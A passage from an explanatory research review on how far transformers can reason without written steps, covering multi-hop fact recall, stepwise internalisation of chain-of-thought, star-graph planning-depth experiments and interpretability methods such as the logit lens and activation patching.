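Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each stored number, d the length of each token's activation vector and H the number of attention heads, the separate channels through which a layer draws on earlier text. The proof assumes that where the network attends does not depend on the starting person. For GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, 8 × p × d × H is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains longer than about 1.2 million hops. The proof establishes that depth must grow with chain length in the worst case, but the bound is too weak to be useful for four-hop chains. The evidence for those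 comes from the experiment, in which the trained networks found each middle person in a higher layer than the one before.

Loops may also help with longer chains. Venuto and Venuto describe work by Kohli and colleagues in which looped networks could follow longer chains than those in their training when the researchers ran them for more loops.

### What carries over to large models

The results from small networks help explain the mixed results from fine-tuning Llama, which could sometimes follow a new fact with an old one but not with another new one. The old fact had probably been used often as a second hop in training. OLMo fits this explanation less well, because it could sometimes use a newly learned fact as the second hop. Perhaps a network trained on many second hops in pretraining stores new facts where it can use them for that step.

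The same reasoning could explain why models did much better with countries than with years as the middle step. Ordinary text often contains phrases such as "the capital of her home country", which use a country as a middle step without naming it. Fewer phrases use a year this way. However, none of these experiments tests this idea, and the earlier explanation, that a country has more coherent facts attached to it, predicts the same result.

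These numbers don't transfer to real data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments every relation is equally common and every link is random, while real facts follow patterns that a model can exploit. Real question sets also have far fewer combinations per fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that networks start to generalise at about 5.4 combined examples per fact, and that one standard set of questions drawn from Wikipedia has about 0.5. Its own Wikidata experiment reached a higher ratio only by using an unusually dense part of the database. Large models still combine many real facts. They may get enough practice from the rest of their training text, or they may need less practice.

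Yao and colleagues' growth rate has the same limitation. Language has far more than 20 relations, so if a model had to see a fixed share of all chains, even three-hop reasoning would be out of reach, yet the best models manage some of it. Ordinary text mixes short chains with long ones and lets a model apply what it learns about one relation to similar ones, and either might reduce the share of chains it needs to see. The growth rate fits the collapse in accuracy at four hops in the models of early 2026, but a shortage of layers would explain that equally well.

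Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that happen to appear near each other in long documents can substitute for explicit combinations. A researcher could test this by counting how often each fact serves as a second step in OLMo 7B's public training text and checking whether the count predicts which two-hop questions the model gets right.

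## Training models to do written steps internally

Some of the small networks that failed to chain facts succeeded once they were trained on those facts in the right form. Researchers can do something similar for calculations. They first train a network to solve problems with every step written out, then remove the steps during further training. If the network still gets new problems right, it is calculating the steps in its activations. This is called implicit chain-of-thought, or internalising the steps.

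### Copying a model that writes its steps

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, had one network learn from the activations of another. Their teacher is a language model fine-tuned to write its steps. As it writes, each layer produces a row of activations for each token, and together the rows form a grid. The researchers took one row per layer along the grid's diagonal, so the higher layers supplied rows from later in the written steps. They then trained the new system in three stages:

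1. A student network received the teacher's rows in place of some of its own activations and learned to produce the answer from them.
2. Another network, the emulator, learned to predict those rows from the question alone.
3. The researchers joined the student to the emulator and trained the pair on correct answers, without the teacher.

GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with 24 layers, answered 2% of five-digit multiplications correctly after ordinary training on questions and answers, and 96% with this method. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, answered 97% of four-digit multiplications correctly but only 10% of five-digit ones. Deng and colleagues suggested that it might have too few layers for the longer calculation. The gains were much smaller on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. GPT-2 Medium scored 22% with this method, 17% after ordinary training, and 44% when it wrote its steps.

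Before the third stage, the system got 9.4% of the word problems in a validation set right, and the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps. After that stage, which let the system depart from the steps it had copied, it got 21.9% right, but the translated words no longer made sense. The emulator has to run every time the system answers, so these results don't show what a single ordinary transformer can do.

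### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, dropped the teacher and the emulator. One ordinary network goes through the whole procedure, which they call stepwise internalisation:

1. Fine-tune the model on questions with full written steps and answers.
2. Delete the first few tokens of the steps from every training example.
3. Continue training on the shortened examples.
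4. Repeat the deletion and the training until no steps are left, then train on questions and answers alone.

In symbols, at training step t the model minimises

−log P(y, z₍ₛ₊₁₎ … zₘ | x), with s = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the written steps. T is the number of training steps in one pass through the data, and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per pass, which was eight for multiplication. Once s reaches m, only the answer is left to predict.

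The paper's example is 12 × 34, with one deletion per stage. The model reads and writes every number with its last digit first, so 12 becomes "2 1" and the product, 408, becomes "8 0 4". The written steps are the partial products 48 and 360.

| Stage | Question | Steps still written | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
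| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1 the model must still write the 4 of 48, so it has to work out the missing 8 internally or reach the same result another way. Each stage adds only a little hidden work to a calculation the model can already do.

Training is easily disrupted because each deletion suddenly changes the task. The researchers reset the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, after every deletion. In about 2% of cases they also removed one or more tokens ahead of schedule to make the next stage less abrupt. Without either measure, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication collapsed during training and did not fully recover. Deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the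 early steps over all the positions in the question, whereas the last steps depend on everything before them and leave only a few positions for the work.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | Written steps | Ordinary training | 2023 distillation | Stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
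| 7 | 100% | 0% | not tested | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | not tested | 99% |

In the same paper, GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit multiplications right without writing out steps, after seeing five solved examples. The small network also multiplied longer numbers than the frontier models in the July 2026 tests could, but it had the advantage of training on 808,000 multiplications of a single size. Writing the last digit first also helps, because carries move from the last digit toward the first. As in the earlier tests, the model spreads the digits of its answer over many forward passes.

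Word problems were harder to internalise:

| Model | Written steps | Ordinary training | Stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Without written steps, Mistral scored 51% and GPT-4 scored 44%, but GPT-4 reached 91% when it wrote the steps. Phi-3, the best of the four fine-tuned models when they wrote steps, gained almost nothing from the method. The length of the steps can't explain the difference from multiplication, because the steps for a word problem have a median of about 20 tokens, compared with 246 for a nine-digit multiplication. The steps for word problems may be harder to learn to do internally because each problem needs its own sequence of operations, while multiplication follows the same procedure every time.

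### What the network learns that ordinary training misses

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* compares two small networks trained from scratch on four-digit multiplication. One was trained in the ordinary way, which fails on this task, as described earlier. The other was trained with stepwise internalisation and got every test problem right. Both have two layers, the fewest layers for which internalisation worked.

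To see what separates them, count the digits of each number from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product depends on a running total:

total(k) = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k, plus the carry from total(k − 1)

The digit is the remainder after dividing the total by 10, and the carry is the rest. For 12 × 34, the totals are:

- 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0
- 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1
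- 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4

The middle digits of a longer product are the hardest. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the 16 single-digit products.

A simple linear formula could recover the running total much more accurately from the successful network's activations than from the failed network's. The successful network's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text. To write each digit of the answer, the second layer collects the products required for that digit. The failed network learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, then one more, but never learned the four in the middle. It still got about 81% of individual digits right.

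The researchers then trained the two-layer network to multiply without any written steps, while also training it to predict the running total at each digit from the output of its second layer. Accuracy rose to 99%. Two layers were therefore enough for the calculation, and ordinary training had failed to find the right weights. The extra training target depends on knowing how multiplication works, so it isn't a general remedy.

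Ordinary training does not always do this badly. GPT-2 Small, which had been pretrained on text, got 29% on the same task after training on ten times as many examples. Deng and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems, with no written steps. Practice on easier cases can evidently replace written steps. It partly did so for networks that had already learned two-hop and three-hop questions, which then needed far fewer four-hop questions in training.

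### When the method provably works

In 2026, two groups proved that training a network to internalise written steps can succeed where direct training fails, and both claim to have done so first. They use a version of the parity problem in which the network must say whether the total of the bits (zeros and ones) at certain secret positions is odd or even. The network must discover those positions from examples. Direct training cannot improve its guess gradually, because a guess with even one wrong position gives the right answer only half the time, the same as chance. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that direct gradient-based training with a realistic number of examples does essentially no better than chance.

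Written steps break the problem into parts that the network can learn separately. Huang and colleagues arrange the steps as a tree. With 16 secret positions, the network first works out the parity of each of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally of all 16. Each of the first eight parities depends on only two bits, so the network can find the right pair from a moderate number of examples.

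The training schedule removes one level of the tree at a time, so 16 positions take four stages instead of the 15 needed to remove one step at a time. A network with one layer per level then computes the answer in one pass. At each stage, the number of examples it needs grows slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. In a test with 30 bits and 16 secret positions, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy, and each layer attended to exactly the two earlier results it had to combine. The network uses the blank positions left by the removed steps as working space, much as large models seem to use filler tokens.

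The proof covers a network already set up for the problem, and training changes only its attention weights. Huang and colleagues set in advance which layer handles which level of the tree, and they fixed the function that combines two bits. They acknowledge this and note that steps in ordinary language have no such clear levels, so developers of large models would need some other rule for deciding what to remove next.

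Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove a similar result for a single layer, with the written steps removed one by one. Their network adds up the bits it attends to, and a fixed final function outputs 1 for odd totals and 0 for even ones. Training only has to find which bits to add. The written steps went through the positions in sequence, but the finished network adds all the bits at once.

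### A limit of training or a limit of layers

Experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this happens in less simplified networks as well. In one task, the network has to give the final value of a counter after up to 25 steps. The counter adds a new number at each step and starts again from zero when it reaches some limit, as a clock does. Four-layer networks never learned this from questions and answers alone. They learned it easily with written steps, and after the researchers gradually removed those steps, many could answer without them. Some one-layer networks succeeded too. When the researchers held the number of parameters fixed, wide networks did better than deep ones, and the method did not work well for networks with a layer for every step.

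A network that has internalised 25 written steps therefore need not perform 25 steps in sequence, so a failure without written steps doesn't prove that a network has too few layers. In 2023, GPT-2 Small scored only 10% on five-digit multiplication because of how it was trained. The same 12-layer network reached 95% a year later, without an emulator.

This argument only works for tasks that have a shallow solution. Addition has one because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Tsilivis and colleagues cite a more general result by Liu and colleagues on any machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to its inputs. The number of layers needed to simulate such a machine grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the width of the network may have to grow with the square of the number of states. That width is manageable for a counter with seven values. A chain of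 facts is also a machine of this kind, but with many thousands of people and places as its states, so the four-hop limit in large models may be harder to train away than the limit on multiplication. None of these experiments tests that.

### Accuracy, cost and scale

Internalising the steps can make a network less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested their counting networks on inputs chosen so that the numbers tended towards particular totals. Networks that wrote their steps did about as well on these as on ordinary inputs. As the researchers removed steps, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell, even in runs where accuracy on ordinary ones stayed near perfect. The network had apparently learned a shortcut that suited its training examples. The researchers cite a study by Lin and colleagues that found the same weakness in language models doing arithmetic, and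 work by Yu and colleagues that had mixed results on more complicated reasoning.

Training also becomes slow as the steps get longer. GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the steps of 11-digit multiplication internally, but it stayed above 70% accuracy while answering four times as fast as with full written steps. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data made training fail on seven-digit multiplication. On nine-digit multiplication, one of two training runs that differed only in their random starting point also failed. At eight tokens per pass, removing a chain of 4,000 tokens, about what Qwen3 writes for an AIME problem with thinking turned off, would take 500 passes. Deng and colleagues conjectured that models with up to a hundred layers could internalise much harder reasoning, but the largest model they tried had seven billion parameters.

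Later work has narrowed the gap on mathematics. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) found in *LoRi* that a model's activations during reasoning vary mostly along a few directions, and they trained student models to match the teacher's activations along those directions. They report that Llama and Qwen models trained this way approach the accuracy of written steps. Other methods, including Coconut and *SIM-CoT* (2025), give the model extra hidden steps before it answers, so they don't measure what a model can do in a single pass.

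Removing the written steps gradually may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues trained one network on a mixture of examples, from those with every step written out to those with none, each with a hint about how long the answer should be. The network learned both to answer immediately and to write out all its steps. When it wrote them out, it did better on unfamiliar inputs than a network trained by gradual removal. They point out that ordinary text also mixes long explanations with short ones. Pretraining might therefore unintentionally teach large models to do some reasoning internally, but the experiment used only counters.

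## Path-finding puzzles that fix the number of planning steps

Latent planning depth is the number of planning steps a model can carry out before it produces its first output token. Measuring it requires a puzzle that can be made harder by exactly one step at a time and that a model can't solve by clever guessing. The star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, nearly meets both requirements.

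### Choosing a branch

A star graph has a source in the middle and several branches of equal length. The target is the last node, or point, on one of the branches, and the model has to name the first node on that branch. Here is a small case with three branches of three nodes, where every branch starts from the source, 7:

- 7, 12, 4, 9
- 7, 3, 15, 8
- 7, 20, 1, 6

If the target is 8, the answer is 3. The model gets only the pairs of connected nodes, in random order: 4–9, 7–3, 1–6, 15–8, 7–12, 20–1, 3–15, 7–20, 12–4.

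A model can't find the answer by looking only near the source. The candidates 12, 3 and 20 each appear in two pairs, one of which includes the source, and they start branches of equal length. The labels are random, so 3 is no more related to 8 than 12 or 20 is. A model that doesn't trace the path between source and target will be right a third of the time.

The easiest way to solve the puzzle is to start from the target, 8, which appears in only one pair, with 15. 15 also appears with 3, and 3 appears with the source, so the answer is 3. A model can also work forwards from the source, but then it has to follow all three branches at once. Either way, a fourth node on each branch would add one more lookup, which can't start until the one before has finished. With only two nodes per branch, the answer is next to the target, so the model doesn't need to plan.

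Researchers count the example as three steps, one for each node on the branch. Solving it takes two lookups to get from 8 to 3 and a third to confirm that 3 is next to the source, so a depth of three is slightly easier than it sounds.

### Complete failure and near-perfect search

The first two sets of results seemed to contradict each other. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 star graphs and had them write out the whole path from source to target. The largest, a pretrained GPT-2 Large with 36 layers, found the right path 49% of the time with two branches, 19% with five and 10% with ten, about the same as picking a branch at random. The test graphs had the same size and shape as the training graphs, so unfamiliar problems don't explain the failure.

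Bachmann and Nagarajan traced the failure to training, when a network predicts each token while it can see the correct tokens before it. Once it can see the 3, it can find 15 with one lookup, and then 8 with another. The network soon learns to follow the pairs outwards from the previous node, so it can learn to plan only from predicting the first node. They named this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. When they gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first node, the networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the target was there.

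The cheat can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 Large also stayed at chance when it had to produce only the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this node is hard to learn because training improves a network gradually, and here there are no partial successes to build on. Suppose a network can perform any of 20 operations at each step, and only one of them is "find the node connected to this one". A four-step puzzle then has 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences of operations, and a sequence with even one wrong operation usually gives a wrong answer. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) compares the problem to parity, which direct training also fails to learn, and argues that once a network has perfected the cheat, the remaining task is at least as hard as parity.

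The networks could represent a solution, since GPT-2 Large got more than 99% right on every kind of graph when Bachmann and Nagarajan had it write the path backwards from the target. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the original failure to training that predicts one token at a time.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) reported in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that a six-layer network could look 20 steps ahead. They trained it on 883 million generated graphs with up to 41 nodes to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. The graphs were more varied than star-shaped graphs, and the puzzles required looking ahead by each distance from one to 20 steps equally often. The network was nearly perfect on new graphs at all of these distances.

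Twenty steps fit into six layers because the network does not go one node at a time. Saparov and colleagues found that it keeps a list, for every node, of the other nodes it can reach, and merges these lists from layer to layer. If 7 can reach 15 in two steps and 15 can reach some other node in two, one merge is enough to establish that 7 can reach that node in four. The distance can therefore double with each layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives an explicit design in which a network with k layers looks ahead

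1 + 2^(k − 3) steps

which comes to nine steps for six layers and 33 for eight. Planning one step further costs another lookup only for a network that works node by node, so a low limit on these puzzles doesn't mean that a network has run out of layers.

The network in this experiment had an advantage over a language model because every position could attend to later text as well as earlier text. A network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Fewer training runs succeeded on larger graphs, and larger networks did not solve this problem.

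### Why easy cases matter

Frydenlund (2025) explains the contradiction in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. He used small eight-layer networks that could attend only to earlier text, as language models do. On star graphs of a single size they failed, even when the graph had only nine nodes and training ran for 100 million examples. He then tried several changes to the training, and many of them let at least some of the networks learn the puzzle:

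- mixing graphs with shorter and longer branches
- placing the target anywhere on its branch, instead of always at the end
- hiding some of the path tokens that the network would otherwise see during training
- training on graphs whose branches split, then testing on ordinary stars

All of these give the network smaller versions of the same problem. If the target in the example is 15 instead of 8, a single lookup gives the answer. Once the network has learned this lookup, it only has to repeat it to get from 8 to 3 and doesn't have to find the whole sequence at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for this exception. If a network already tends to use the same operation at every step, it has only 20 possibilities to try instead of 160,000.

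A curriculum is a training schedule that moves from easy problems to hard ones. Saparov and colleagues did not order their graphs by difficulty, but every distance was equally common, so the problems with short distances could serve the same purpose. Training a network to predict several tokens at once also works, at least on small graphs. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduced the failure on star graphs with two branches of five nodes and found that networks trained this way succeeded.

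Frydenlund showed that ordinary training can solve small star graphs, but none of his remedies kept working as he added branches or made them longer, so he left open whether it can solve large ones. He ran every setting from five random starting points. Some settings succeeded only occasionally, so a researcher who ran each one once could easily have concluded that the puzzle was impossible.

### Training at one depth only

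Most planning strategies don't come with a set of easier versions for a model to learn from. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) therefore asked how deep a strategy a model can find without them. They trained each model on star graphs with a fixed number of branches and a fixed depth, and it only had to name the first node. This removes the Clever Hans cheat, because there are no later nodes to predict.

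Chance depends on the number of branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of branches. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A result counted as better than guessing only if a guesser would match it less than once in 100,000 tries. On a test of 100 questions with ten branches, this requires at least 26 right answers. Xu and colleagues credited a model with a given depth if it met this threshold for any of five branch numbers (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10).

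The table shows how many of the five branch numbers each model passed after training at each depth. A dash means the researchers stopped before that depth because the model had failed at a lower one.

| Model | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
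| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer and was pretrained on a vast amount of text, yet it could plan only two steps further. Size made more difference to the number of branches a model could handle. The small transformer failed on puzzles with ten branches even when they needed only three steps, while every large model solved them.

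The small transformer's result contradicts the 2024 failure less than it appears to. Bachmann and Nagarajan included the source when they counted the length of a path, so their shortest graphs had a depth of four by Xu and colleagues' count. The small transformer also failed at that depth, even with 32 layers instead of eight. The earlier experiments started one step beyond what a network of this kind can learn on its own.

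The models learned in two stages. They first learned to name some neighbour of the source, which brought them up to chance. Accuracy then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance. Results near the limit on steps seem to depend partly on luck. GPT-4o learned the five-step puzzle with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four, and Qwen3-8B learned the four-step puzzle with every number of branches except two. A model that lacked the capacity for a puzzle should not be able to solve the same puzzle with more branches. Repeated training runs, like Frydenlund's, might have turned some of the failures into successes and perhaps raised the limit by a step.

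The small transformer was trained on 100,000 examples for each puzzle, the 32-billion-parameter models on 2,000, and GPT-4o on only 100 because of the cost. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise GPT-4o's limit, but they doubt it because the open models failed just as abruptly with more examples. Training on 100 million examples did not help Frydenlund's small networks either.

Outsiders can't fine-tune GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, so the researchers tested it without further training, with its reasoning setting at "none". It reached a depth of five without worked examples. With three solved puzzles of the same shape in the prompt, it reached seven and failed at eight. The figure of five is probably too low, because at six steps the model scored above chance for all five numbers of branches and, with ten branches, seems to have missed the threshold by one answer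 out of 100.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues next took each model trained on the hardest puzzle it had fully learned and tested it on branches of other lengths. Qwen3-32B, trained on five steps, did better than chance up to eight. GPT-4o reached at least eight. The paper's summary gives eight steps as the limit for the best models, but its detailed results put GPT-4o four steps beyond its training, which would be nine. Yet models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance.

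A model can therefore carry out a strategy at a depth where it could not have found that strategy. Xu and colleagues use "discovery ceiling" for the greatest depth at which a model can find a strategy in training, and "generalisation ceiling" for the greatest depth at which it can still carry that strategy out. At five steps, some training runs find the backward search, and a model that has learned it only needs to repeat the same lookup to handle a longer branch. A model that starts at seven steps has to get all seven right before it receives any reward in training.

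The errors on longer branches suggest that the models were still tracing the branch back from the target when they failed. In about 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on three steps, named a node on the correct branch that was too far from the source, as it would if it stopped tracing back too early. Such errors made up a smaller share in larger models, which Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute to those models having learned several strategies at once.

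Writing out the steps removes the difficulty. When trained to write the path back from the target ("8, 15, 3" in the example), the language models learned within about 20 training updates and solved 20-step puzzles almost perfectly. Gradually removing those written steps increased the number of steps the small transformer could do without writing from three to six, but only on graphs with two branches.

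It is unclear whether GPT-5.4's seven steps reflect its ability to discover a strategy or to carry out a known one. Xu and colleagues treat seven as a minimum for what the model could discover, because every model they could fine-tune did at least as well after fine-tuning as with examples in the prompt. But GPT-5.4 may have seen graph puzzles of many lengths in training, which would have given it the curriculum that the experiment was meant to exclude. In that case, the result measures how far it can carry out a strategy it already had.

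### Backward search in the attention maps

To see how the small transformer solves the puzzle, Xu and colleagues recorded which earlier text the last position attends to. They measured what share of its attention to pairs went to those on the path between source and target. If the network attended equally to every branch, that share would be 1/k.

On the four-step puzzles, which the network failed, the shares were almost exactly 1/k for k branches, from 0.49 with two branches to 0.10 with ten. On the three-step puzzles that it solved, the share was well above 1/k when there were three or more branches. With four or five branches, the order of the steps was also visible, as lower layers attended to the target and higher layers to pairs closer and closer to the source. With two branches there was no such pattern even when the network succeeded, possibly because it follows one branch forwards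 and chooses the other if the target isn't there.

Attention shows where a network takes information from, but not whether that information affects the answer. Saparov and colleagues had stronger evidence for their list-merging method because they changed individual attention weights and parts of the input and checked whether the network's output changed. The two networks may have learned different methods, since merging lists helps little when there are only three steps. In the large language models, the only sign of backward search is the errors on the correct branch.

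### How far one puzzle goes

Frydenlund doubts that star graphs test planning. In some of his experiments, a network had to write the first node of every branch next to the last node of the same branch before it answered. This only requires following each branch to its end, without having to choose between them, yet the networks learned to solve the puzzle in only four of 80 runs. The hard part seems to be piecing a branch together from shuffled pairs. He warns against using graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search.

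Solving the puzzle backwards takes a chain of lookups in the prompt, much like following the chains of invented names in *ImplicitHop*, where the strongest model's accuracy halved between five hops and six. GPT-5.4's skill on star graphs, with examples, fell from 0.82 at five steps to 0.63 at six. The models and scoring differ, but both tests suggest that a single pass starts to fail after roughly five to seven dependent lookups, even when the model doesn't have to recall any facts. Neither test requires a model to compare several outcomes or allow for how somebody else will respond, as most real planning does.

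The experiment is also harsher than ordinary training in that it gives the model no easier cases to learn from. Pretraining text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so a model will seldom have to find a long strategy without a shorter one to build on. Xu and colleagues did not fine-tune the large models on mixed depths, so their results don't show how many steps these models can manage when easy cases are available. Saparov and colleagues reached 20 steps by training on a mixture designed for the purpose, which ordinary text is unlikely to match.

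Other puzzles may give different trends. The nodes in a star graph are meaningless numbers, and Frydenlund suspects that meaningful nodes would make a branch easier to reconstruct. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that, among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models are better at preparing for a later word, such as choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming. That kind of planning may require looking only one step ahead, so the result doesn't contradict a limit on planning depth.

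The limit on unwritten planning steps also depends on a model's architecture. A looped network suits a puzzle that repeats the same lookup, and Saparov and colleagues list looped transformers among the changes that might make search easier to learn. Sheffield and colleagues developed their depth measure partly to support a proposal that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures may allow. Without such disclosure, outsiders would have to rerun puzzles like these on each new model to find out whether the limit has changed.

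## How hops and sums appear inside the network

Researchers can look for the unwritten middle step of a two-hop question in the activations of models with public weights, and AI companies can look for it in their own models. Some methods read an activation, while others replace it and check whether the answer changes. Researchers need both, because an activation can contain the middle step even if the network doesn't use it to produce the answer.

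### Reading an activation and replacing it

To complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model that works in steps gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

At the top of a transformer, a fixed matrix turns the last row of activations into a score for every token on the model's list. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a row from a lower layer, as if the network had finished there:

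probabilities = softmax(W × norm(x))

Here x is the row, norm is the rescaling that the network normally does before the final step, W is the matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Texas" is among the most probable words in a middle layer, that row contains information about the state.

Finding "Texas" inside the network doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. The word often follows "Dallas", so the network might represent "Texas" even if it got "Austin" from a memorised link with "Dallas". The lens can also miss information, since lower layers may store it in a different format from the one the matrix decodes.

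Activation patching tests whether the model's answer depends on a particular row of activations. The researcher runs the model on a similar prompt about Oakland, saves its activations, and runs the Dallas prompt again with one row replaced by the saved one. If the model answers "Sacramento", its answer depends on something in that row. If it still answers "Austin", the row may not matter, or the network may have another way to reach the answer.

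The choice of row matters because overwriting the last row just below the top layer would produce "Sacramento" in any model, since that row already contains the finished answer by then. A patch can also change the answer just by damaging the network, so the result is most informative when the new answer is the one expected from the copied activation.

### Texas replaced by California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made this kind of swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features", instead of overwriting whole rows. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features activate which others to diagram how the model gets to "Austin". The Dallas features activate the Texas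 features, the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital, and the two together lead to "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut to the answer alongside this route.

The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the model gave completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found in the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

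This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as a middle step for this prompt, but it doesn't show how often models use such steps. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from the successes.

### Weaker signs of the second hop

Yang and colleagues had looked for the same two steps on a much larger scale in February 2024, before they built their test with the document search. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types.

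One test of the first hop compared a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" with the same prompt about the singer of "Thriller". If the network identifies the singer, the logit lens should give Stevie Wonder's name a higher probability at the end of the "Superstition" description than at the end of the "Thriller" one. Chance alone would make it higher half the time. At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of the prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest.

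To test the second hop, the researchers adjusted the activation slightly in the direction that most increased the lens's probability for Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether this moved the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of the prompts in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. Chance is again 50%.

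Larger models were therefore better at working out whom a description refers to, but no better at using the result. That would explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink as GPT-3 grew. Each test records only whether a number went up, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one, and the percentages don't measure how often a model reasons in two steps. The study also looked at a single position and changed one layer at a time, so it may have missed reasoning spread over several positions or layers.

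Results varied widely by question type. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, the largest model showed the first-hop sign every time at its best layer and the second-hop sign 82% of the time. The bridge entity in those prompts is a country, the kind that models handled best in the later test.

### Middle steps that arrive too late

If the bridge entity often appears too high in the network for the remaining layers to use it, we would expect the second hop to be weak. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured when the entity appears. They wrote 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and dropped those that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer".

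Researchers read a model's activations with Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to interpret them. They give the model a prompt with a few names and descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", followed by a placeholder. They replace the placeholder's activation with one from the original question, and the model continues the text. If it begins to describe John Lennon, for example, the activation contained information about him. Patchscopes can recover whole names, while the logit lens gives single tokens, and it works better than the logit lens in the lower layers.

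The researchers looked for the bridge entity at the word "Imagine" and for the answer at the last word of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
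| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

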